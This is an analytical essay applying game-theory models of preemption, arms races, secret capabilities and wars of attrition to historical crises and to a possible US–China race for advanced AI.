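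*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) proves a general result of this kind for arms races. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Every country would rather build than be the only one without the weapons, and a few would build even if they knew the other would not. In terms of thresholds, fear spreads until every country builds if, for any given probability that the rival will build, at least that share of countries would build in response. This is true however rare the truly aggressive countries are. The condition holds in the example with thresholds from 0 to 0.8, where, for instance, just over half of governments would strike at a 40 per cent risk. It fails when thresholds start at 0.2, because only 5 per cent would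 strike at a 10 per cent risk.

The spiral depends on each country being unsure of the other's preferences. If everyone knows one country's preferences and that country is not aggressive, there is an equilibrium in which both countries almost always refrain from building.

Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can prevent most of these arms races, even when countries can lie without penalty. Fearon found that such talk usually leaves the risk of war unchanged, but his two sides were haggling over a prize, whereas many of the countries in this model mainly want to do whatever the other does. In the equilibrium Baliga and Sjöström describe, the most aggressive countries pretend to be peaceful, the peaceful ones say truthfully that they are, and those in between talk tough. Two countries that both talk tough can avoid building weapons, because an aggressive country would have pretended to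 be peaceful. Two that both sound peaceful usually avoid a race too, although one of them occasionally turns out to have lied. If one talks tough and the other sounds peaceful, both build. When aggressive countries are rare enough, almost every meeting is between two peaceful ones, so few races start.

Hitler is an example of the aggressor who sounds peaceful, since in 1935 he signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's without intending to keep it. The result also depends on governments finding tough talk reassuring, which is harder to believe. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk will not fix an unreliable warning system. Talk also does not help when the advantage of striking first is so large that a country would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

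### When the two sides see things slightly differently

Even very small doubts can undo a peace that both sides want. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) study two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as attacking a peaceful rival is no better than peace, which means *a* must be at least zero in the notation above. The harm a surprise attack would do to its victim doesn't matter, because neither side expects one.

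They then suppose that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Even if these estimates are almost perfect, peace between equally armed sides now survives only if a is larger than b − m, which means the threshold must be above 50 per cent. If a side's estimate is so low that it is only just willing to wait, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it faces roughly an even chance of attack. A side that would strike at even odds can't wait there, so it has to start striking at a higher estimate, where the same problem arises. The condition holds for the countries with secure second strikes but not for those with exposed missiles.

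More destructive weapons can therefore make peace less stable. Suppose a, m and b are 40, 60 and 75, which gives a threshold of 73 per cent. A new weapon raises them to 45, 70 and 130. Every kind of war is now worse, but the threshold falls to 43 per cent because the weapon adds most to the losses of a side caught by surprise. Once weapons are destructive enough, however, it hardly matters who fires first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this difference could help explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

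They also find that peace may be easier to keep if one side is much stronger. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would gain little by launching one. But the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack. A large American lead in AI might likewise reduce the danger of a war that neither country wanted, but it might also make the United States more tempted to start a war.

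In all these models, one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that this happens only if the losses from conflict are fairly small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, one side's toughness tends to make the other back down, as when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge.

### The security dilemma

Countries often frighten each other without meaning to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained how the steps a country takes to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours then take similar steps, and all of them may end up less secure than when they started. He thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending and when countries couldn't tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

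Nobody yet knows whether powerful AI would favour attackers, but it would be hard to classify as defensive or offensive. An AI that finds flaws in its owner's software so engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's software. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Americans might see that as a precaution against falling behind, but Chinese leaders could easily see it as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues warn that with such a programme the United States could provoke China into a race it has not yet seriously joined.

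Scholars disagree about why such spirals happen. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Jervis thought they happen partly because leaders don't understand them. If he was right, explaining the problem to leaders should help. But in the models above, both sides understand their situation perfectly and may still fight, so they would need safer weapons or better information about each other.

During the Cold War, supporters of a tough policy rejected the idea that distrust causes war. They argued that wars happen because nobody has deterred an aggressor, and that friendliness would only invite attack. Baliga and Sjöström say their model cannot settle this argument, because it assumes that distrust is the problem. On Chinese AI, American policymakers face the same choice between reassurance and toughness. Reassurance works well on a frightened rival but could help an aggressive one catch up.

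### Which uses of AI would make it more tempting to strike first?

The most dangerous uses of AI would let an attacker escape retaliation. Suppose AI helped both sides find some of each other's submarines and mobile launchers, reducing a from 90 to 30 and m from 95 to 60. If b stayed at 100, the threshold would fall from 95 to 43 per cent. Finding every submarine might well be impossible, but fear would become much more dangerous even if AI found only some of them.

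Missile defence could have a similar effect even if it was far from perfect. A system that can stop twenty warheads is almost useless against an attack with a thousand, but it might stop most of the fifteen left to a country that had been struck first. Such a system therefore protects a country best when that country has struck first. In a separate paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that peace becomes harder to keep when only the stronger country acquires them, because that country then has less retaliation to fear.

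AI could also reduce the time leaders have to decide. Suppose that in a crisis they think there is a 2 per cent chance that an attack is under way. Their warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack rises to about 29 per cent. That is above the threshold for the side with exposed missiles, so it will strike if it has to decide at once. If it has time to consult a second, equally reliable system and that one detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. A side with a secure second strike can wait in either case.

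Rendall and colleagues point out that military AI is likely to shorten crises, which may tempt governments to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay involved in such decisions. But a weaker country that was losing ground might find automation attractive, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automatic retaliation can help deter an attack, since an attacker can no longer hope to escape punishment by killing the other side's leaders. But it also increases the chance of an accidental attack, and the rival will take that chance into account when it decides whether to wait or strike first.

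Other uses of AI would make waiting safer. AI could combine data from many sensors quickly enough to give leaders more time, provided the sensors do not all fail for the same reason. It could help countries hide their launchers or check that a rival is keeping to an arms control agreement. Schelling's advice about padlocks suggests that a country with better AI might even help its rival protect the rival's nuclear command systems from hackers. The country would give up a possible weapon, but its rival would have less reason to fire in a panic.

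### How often do countries strike out of fear?

Preemptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and counted only three that began mainly as preemptive attacks: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

Even these cases fit the model imperfectly. German leaders in 1914 believed they had to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising, which gave them a strong reason to move quickly. But some historians think they wanted a war anyway, before Russia grew stronger, which would make it a preventive war. China intervened in Korea as American-led forces approached its border, partly because it feared they would not stop there. Israel's attack on Egypt comes closest to the model. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers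 and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Both countries' air forces were vulnerable on the ground, and Israel destroyed most of Egypt's in a morning. Scholars still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive, preventive or both, which looks very different from Reiter's figure. But his data cannot separate the two kinds, and he counts almost any war in which a country content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His estimate is therefore compatible with Reiter's if most of the wars he counted were preventive.

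One possible reason for the rarity is that going first seldom helps enough. Game Theory 101's introductory *Preemptive War* explains that a first-strike advantage removes every possible bargain only if it is larger than the total cost of war. Suppose that in the earlier example of Fearon's model, A had a 65 per cent chance of winning if it struck first and a 55 per cent chance if B did. The bargaining range would shrink from 0.5–0.75 to 0.55–0.7, leaving less room for a deal. It would disappear only if the difference between striking first and being struck first exceeded 25 percentage points, and few weapons offer that much.

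Reiter also stressed the political damage a country can suffer by firing the first shot. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack within hours. The chief of staff proposed an air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American support. In the model, a side that is almost certain it will be attacked should strike first as long as m is less than b. Meir in effect judged that striking first would hurt Israel more than waiting, once she counted the loss of American help.

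The historical record may make the fear of being attacked first look less dangerous than it is. Governments that understood the danger spent heavily on submarines and warning systems, which partly explains the lack of preemptive wars since then. AI could weaken some of those protections. World War I, one of the three preemptive wars Reiter identifies, was also among the deadliest wars in history.

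The best-known nuclear scare of this kind took place in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations between the superpowers were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert.

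There is still no agreement on how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that judgement, and thought the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without meaning to. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Soviet-bloc archives, argued in 2020 that the Soviet side knew it was watching an exercise and did not expect an attack.

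The alert shows that at least some Soviet commanders took precautions, but it doesn't show that they planned to strike. Both superpowers had submarines that could retaliate, so striking first would have made sense only if Soviet leaders were almost certain of an attack, and no known document suggests that they were. If they were frightened, though, Perroots's advice may have mattered a great deal, because a higher American alert was one of the signs that Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for.

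## What happens when each side can hide how capable it is?

Governments have to judge how strong a rival is as well as what it intends, and the rival often has good reason to hide its strength. In the 1960s, the US Navy learned to track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover even part of its ability to track the submarines.

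### When to show a secret weapon

A method of finding submarines or disabling missiles may stop working once the enemy learns about it, whereas a tank still works. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that this creates a dilemma, because a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but doesn't reveal it in time to prevent an attack. A government could announce that it has a secret weapon and withhold the details, but its rival may think it is bluffing. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also help the rival work out a defense.

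Secrets like these can make a deal impossible. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Suppose each side has a secret weapon that shifts the odds by 20 percentage points, and the two weapons cancel out. Each side knows only about its own weapon, so A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, while B puts A's chance at 40 per cent. With the same costs of war as before, A will take no less than 0.7 of the prize and B no less than 0.45, which add up to more than the whole. If both revealed their weapons, they would agree on the odds and could settle. But if only A revealed its weapon, and B found a defence against it, A's chance of winning would fall to 40 per cent. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its secret, and both stay too optimistic.

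Governments do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in peacetime, governments are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability and the rival might struggle to counter it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted radio messages to show that Soviet officials were lying about it. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States was also working around that time on a way to interfere with Soviet command systems. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

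A state can also show what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding Soviet spies false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and notes that total secrecy also has a military drawback, because forces that cannot practise with a weapon may use it badly.

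An AI system that finds flaws in a rival's military software would be very hard to use as a deterrent. To prove that the system had found a flaw, its owner would have to reveal it, and the rival would then fix it. But if the system could find new flaws faster than the rival fixed old ones, its owner could reveal a few and replace them.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

In Powell's model, power shifts whether or not anyone wants it to. But many large shifts happen because a government decides to build something, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that this changes when war can occur. If a rival can see the decision and would rather fight than accept the result, it can credibly threaten to attack. The first country foresees this and doesn't build, so there is no war. War becomes possible when the country can build in secret.

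In a simplified version, a weak country would gain 10 points from having a weapon, and a strong country would lose 10. Building it would take 3 points from the weak country. A preventive war would stop the programme, but the strong country would lose 2 points and the weak one 10. If the strong country were sure to notice a programme, the weak country would lose 3 points on it only to be attacked, so it would never start.

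Now suppose that the strong country's spies find only a quarter of programmes, though they never raise a false alarm. If the strong country attacked only when it had proof, the weak country could expect

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 − 3 = 2

from building the weapon, so it would go ahead. But if the strong country expected that, it would attack even without proof. Building would then be a waste of money, so the weak country would not do it, and the strong country would have no reason to attack.

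In equilibrium, neither side is predictable. The weak country builds a quarter of the time. When the strong country's spies find nothing, it believes there is still a 20 per cent chance of a hidden programme. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as its loss from war, and it attacks 40 per cent of the time. Four out of five of these attacks hit a country that had no programme.

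Even imperfect detection can prevent this. If spies found more than 35 per cent of programmes, the weak country would no longer gain by building, even if the strong country attacked only when it had proof. A more valuable weapon makes things worse. If the weak country gained 20 from it and the strong one lost 20, the strong country would attack without proof 76 per cent of the time. These results match Debs and Monteiro's general finding that war is more likely when information is poor and when the possible shift in power is large compared with the losses from a preventive war.

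### Iraq in 2003

The American-led forces that invaded Iraq in March 2003 found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro argue that the decision to invade was mistaken but could have been rational. American leaders expected to win easily, as they had in 1991, and thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be almost immune to attack.

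The terrorist attacks of September 2001 made American leaders trust their intelligence agencies less and worry more that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster as a certainty. In the example above, the strong country attacks without proof when the chance of a programme is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from the weapon. If it would lose 2 from war and 200 from the weapon, the threshold is 1 per cent.

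The same reasoning helps explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could do terrible damage to America's allies with ordinary weapons, so a war would have been far more destructive. Getting the bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few good military options against North Korea.

It is harder to understand why Saddam Hussein did not do more to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström study a small power that can refuse inspections and leave a big power unsure whether it is armed. A country that already benefits from its enemies' suspicions has less reason to pay for an arsenal, so ambiguity may reduce the spread of weapons. But it also leads to some attacks on countries that don't have any.

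Suppose a country has two enemies. A neighbour would gain 3 by invading if the country is unarmed and lose 12 if it is armed, so the neighbour stays out if it thinks the chance of a weapon is above 20 per cent. A distant superpower attacks if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. As long as both enemies put the chance between 20 and 50 per cent, the country is safe from both without building a weapon. But if the superpower's threshold falls to 10 per cent, at least one of them will attack whatever chance they both assign.

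Saddam seems to have been in a similar position. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that he had wanted Iran, Israel and people at home to be unsure whether he had any. Debs and Monteiro reply that he had been addressing these audiences for more than a decade, so that motive cannot explain why war came in 2003. In the example, too, the superpower's threshold changes while the country's behaviour stays the same.

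They were answering the political scientist David Lake, who thought that theories of rational bargaining left out too much. He argued that American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended and failed to find out what a war would cost, while Saddam misjudged American determination. The last weeks before the war partly support him. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Either American leaders gave this too little weight, or they were willing to go to war over so small a risk that no inspection could have satisfied them.

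### The missile gap

Khrushchev tried a similar bluff in October 1957, when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials couldn't check, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. If so, it might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and fear of such an attack could make a government strike first.

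American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply over the following year. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. That October, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that the United States could do as much damage after suffering a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by launching one.

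The new information calmed American fears of an imminent Soviet lead but did not stop the arms race. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The Soviet Union had lost the benefit of its bluff, and many historians think this was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

### Does openness make a race safer?

A country that feels it is losing a race may also cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two countries racing to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a country down, so its performance in the race is x − s. If it leads its rival's performance by L, its chance of winning is

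P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × L)),

where e is about 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of luck. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent.

Only the winner uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for both countries. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If η is 1, a country would find its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The expected payoff for country 1 is therefore

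P × s1 + (1 − P) × (1 − η) × s2.

The equilibria are simplest when m is so large that the country with the better performance always wins. The table uses η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, from one of the paper's simulations. Safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| What each country knows | Winner's safety level | Example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country's capability | μ / (2η) | Any pair of countries | 20% |
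| Only its own capability | x / (1 + η) | Winner's capability is 1 | 47% |
| Only its own capability | x / (1 + η) | Winner's capability is 0.5 | 74% |
| Both capabilities | Gap in capability / η | Gap of 0.1 | 89% |
| Both capabilities | Gap in capability / η | Gap of 0.9 or more | 0% |

If a country knows only its own capability, it takes more risks when it is weak, because it suspects that it is behind. If both capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between them. A leader far ahead can be safe without losing its lead, but two close rivals skip almost every safety precaution. The risk is lowest when neither country knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether skipping precautions would help. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues regard such total ignorance as unrealistic, since a country usually knows something about its own abilities.

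The danger generally grows with m, which reflects how decisive a small lead is, because when m is higher, giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the simulation, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As a small lead becomes less decisive, countries that can see each other's capabilities are quick to become more careful. Countries that can't see them respond more slowly, and the weak ones go on taking risks. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that openness could be more dangerous, but it assumed that the better performer always wins.

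The race for the atomic bomb shows how m can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would take, and secrecy and spending grew. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that fear of a German bomb also made the American government more willing to continue despite the physicist Edward Teller's worry that a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Germany was in fact far from a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the American one if he had known this.

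Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with other cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried to launch their own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. During the supposed missile gap, the United States wrongly thought it was far behind and could not check, so it rushed to build more missiles. These examples fit the model, but four or five hand-picked cases can't test it. In addition, the main danger of the missile build-up was war, whereas the model is about accidents.

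The risk rises in two extensions of the model. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both countries spend less on safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If one country cares less about a disaster, its more careful rival also spends less on safety to keep up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of a separate model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap makes a race safer between countries that are not very hostile but more dangerous between bitter enemies.

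### What can an outsider see of a rival's AI?

Satellites can show a rival's data centres but not the algorithms running inside them. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can also estimate how many a rival has bought, though smuggling makes this harder. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model designs and better ways to learn from data may matter as much as chips. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when R1 was released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had used far less computing power than its American competitors.

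Visible signs are also easy to misread. A government that saw China stockpiling chips might conclude that China was rushing to build superintelligence when it was expanding a national cloud computing service. The government could make the opposite mistake if a rival's breakthrough needed no new buildings. As with Iraq, a government could attack a programme that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Poor visibility is therefore a serious problem for any plan to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI.

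Some of the most important AI systems may have no users outside the company that built them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. That delay of about seven months matches Epoch AI's estimate of the average American lead over China since 2023. A company could keep a much better model to itself for longer and use it to do more AI research. Outsiders might learn of it only from a leak, a spy or the company's own announcement.

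Tests of released models don't settle how capable a rival's AI is either. Rendall and colleagues say that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". People usually compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But a model may have seen the questions during training, and its score can depend heavily on the tools and computing time it gets. A developer could also make a model do badly on purpose.

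Even perfectly accurate test scores for AI models would not measure national power. If two countries have identical models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run about five times as many copies, which could matter a great deal for research or hacking. A country that uses a slightly worse model well in its armed forces may also be stronger than one that has a better model but hasn't used it.

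AI looks like a dangerous case in Debs and Monteiro's model because detection is poor and the possible shift in power is large. But the losses from war matter too. If a government would lose 50 units from a war and 60 from the rival's AI, it would attack only if it were at least 83 per cent sure that the programme was real, and poor detection makes it hard to be that sure. Secrecy might therefore protect an American or Chinese programme from open attack. It would do less for a weaker country, which a great power could attack with few losses. It would also do less against covert sabotage, where the expected losses are so small that a government might act on much weaker evidence.

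Whether more openness would make an AI race safer depends on how decisive a small lead is. If progress comes mainly from making larger versions of known systems, the side with a small lead can be fairly confident of winning. Publishing evidence that the United States and China are close might then encourage both to cut corners on safety. If powerful AI requires new ideas that either side could stumble upon, a small lead matters less and openness is more likely to help. Nobody knows which description is right. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid progress could add to the danger by convincing governments that cutting corners will help them win.

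### How spying changes the picture

Spies can correct some of these mistakes, but they usually steal as well as observe. Soviet spies probably brought forward the first Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. As AI Frontiers points out, it is hard to separate watching a rival's progress from stealing its work. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a spy who reveals a wide gap may calm the race. But a spy who steals the leader's methods closes the gap, and if m is high, the danger is greatest when two rivals are close and know it.

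China's laboratories are also harder to spy on than American ones, according to AI Frontiers, because China has a closed political system and stronger domestic surveillance. Chinese companies do release many of their models for anyone to download, so the United States can learn a lot about those models but nothing about any the companies hold back. China may therefore know roughly how capable American AI is, while American officials have to guess about China's. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to make its AI look worse than it is, whereas Khrushchev made his missile force look stronger than it was.

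Spying can also cause a crisis. A government that finds foreign hackers inside an AI company's network may not be able to tell whether they came to copy files or to destroy them. If it assumes the worst, it might treat spying as the start of an attack.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

If uncertainty is dangerous, it might be better to get through it quickly. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, an essay in the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, Cornell University political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. Rendall and colleagues list her essay among works suggesting that advanced AI might give governments better information and reduce the errors of judgement that lead to war.

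The missile gap lends some support to this view, because American fears eased once satellites showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. If AI turns out to spread slowly through armies and economies, or to leave nuclear deterrence intact, governments would benefit from finding out early, because much of the fear described so far would be unfounded.

But clarity helps only if the truth is reassuring, and for British leaders in 1939 it was not. If both sides rush to find out who is ahead, they will also spend less on safety. The United States took almost four years to learn that Khrushchev had been bluffing, and the balance of power did not shift against it in the meantime. If AI can change that balance within months, governments may learn who is ahead only when it is too late to respond.

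## Why do standoffs end in drastic moves?

Two governments that could destroy each other have little reason to start a war on purpose, even if each fears the other's AI. But they may still be stuck in a dispute that neither wants to lose. Each then looks for a way to pressure the other, and the longer this continues, the more likely something is to go badly wrong.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

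A government's threat to destroy itself along with its rival is hard to believe. But the government can do something that might lead to a war nobody chose, such as sending warships to stop the rival's merchant ships. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. The second has no reason to believe the first will jump, but if the first walks out onto loose stones, both may fall, so the second has a reason to give him what he wants.

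Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, worked out how much risk a side would accept. Suppose it gains W if its rival gives in, loses C if it concedes, and loses D if there is a disaster. It knows that the rival will yield unless disaster comes first, and the chance of disaster is r. Holding out is then worth (1 − r) × W − r × D, and conceding is worth −C. The side should hold out as long as r is no more than

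(W + C) / (W + D).

If a rival would gain 10 by winning the standoff, lose 10 by conceding and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, it will accept a risk of catastrophe of about 2 per cent rather than concede. If conceding would threaten its survival, so that it would lose 500 instead of 10, it will accept a risk of about 50 per cent.

Powell calls this maximum a state's resolve. Resolve also rises when disaster looks less terrible. If a missile defence halved D, resolve would rise from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. Powell concluded that unless an American missile defence worked extremely well, it would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely, because American leaders would push harder in a crisis.

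When both sides know which of them has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side would lose even if it ran a risk. A crisis starts when each side thinks it probably has more resolve than its rival. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are risks of disaster. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the loser was willing to bid. Because neither can be sure of winning, each usually stops well short of the greatest risk it would accept. In one of Powell's examples, a state that would accept a 10 per cent risk runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

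### Why each side holds out

Game theorists call this kind of standoff a war of attrition. Each side keeps spending money or taking risks until one of them gives up. At every stage, each side has to decide whether its rival is likely enough to yield soon to justify holding out.

Suppose each round of a standoff carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and W and C are both 10. A side should hold out for another round only if its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to yield in that round. If C is 500, the side can accept a 2 per cent risk of disaster for a 2 per cent chance that the rival yields. Over ten such rounds, the chance of disaster is 18 per cent. A sensible government can end up running that risk because it decides one round at a time, when the earlier rounds have already passed and the next looks worthwhile on its own.

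Each side also learns about the other as the standoff continues. Suppose the government with C at 500 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will never yield, and that otherwise the rival has a 50 per cent chance of yielding in each round. The government starts with a 25 per cent chance of winning in the next round. Each time the rival holds out, it becomes more likely that it will never yield, and the government's chance of winning in the next round falls to 17 per cent, then 10, 6, 3 and 1.5. At that point, after five rounds and a total risk of nearly 10 per cent, the government should concede.

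In a real standoff, the rival is making the same calculation. Each side knows that holding out makes it look tougher, which is another reason not to give in yet. In an earlier model, Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* found that the tougher side doesn't always win. How long a government holds out depends on its own resolve and on how tough it thinks its rival is, so a government with a reputation for toughness may outlast one that cares more about the dispute.

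### Why it gets harder to back down

So far, we have assumed that a side loses as much by conceding early as by conceding late. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) drops that assumption. In its model, people at home punish leaders who back down, and these "audience costs" grow as the public confrontation goes on.

In the example above with a 2 per cent risk per round, a leader who would lose 50 by conceding needs a 32 per cent chance that the rival will yield in the next round to justify going on. If speeches and troop movements have raised the loss to 200, an 8 per cent chance is enough. The leader may therefore go on even though the rival looks more stubborn than before.

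Audience costs can also help prevent war, because they make a public threat more credible and the rival may back down in time. Fearon found that the side with higher audience costs is less likely to retreat, so he expected democracies to have an advantage. But both leaders may make public threats before either has learned enough about the other, and both may then prefer war to the humiliation of retreating. A leader can even rule out retreat deliberately by making a commitment that is impossible to take back.

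Political scientists still disagree about whether audience costs matter much. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two disputes, over how much leaders suffer for backing down and over how to measure this. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who studied actual crises, argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out. The question is hard to settle from history because the leaders who would suffer most for backing down have the strongest reason not to.

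### Control and luck in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) treats the thirteen days of the crisis as a war of attrition in which the leaders were losing control of the risk.

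In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both leaders took risks deliberately but tried to limit them. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike his military chiefs wanted, and the navy let some ships with harmless cargo through. The Soviet leadership had decided by 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it first wanted to "look around" for a better deal. The most dangerous days came after the Soviet leadership had decided it could accept a retreat.

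On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, and his men shot down an American spy plane. Another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American warships confronted a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's account, which Dixit and colleagues retell, the submarine surfaced at night and its captain mistook flares from American aircraft for an attack. He ordered a dive and told his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American ship signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

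Estimates of the danger varied widely in Washington. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and others recalled that he later put it between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, a junior adviser, thought it was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no sensible choice but to give in. Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures were right, because he had not known how little control the leaders had over their own forces.

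Dixit and colleagues put the total risk of disaster at nearly 60 per cent, but they describe their model's inputs as guesses. Two of those guesses raise the estimate. The first is that nuclear war was at most ten times as bad for either side as backing down. By Powell's formula, even a government with the greatest fear of war would then accept a risk of up to 18 per cent. If war were a hundred times as bad, the limit would be 2 per cent, and most governments would have conceded earlier. The second is that disaster was certain if the crisis continued past 28 October, because an American attack would have followed. An attack might well have led to nuclear war, but it is not certain that it would have.

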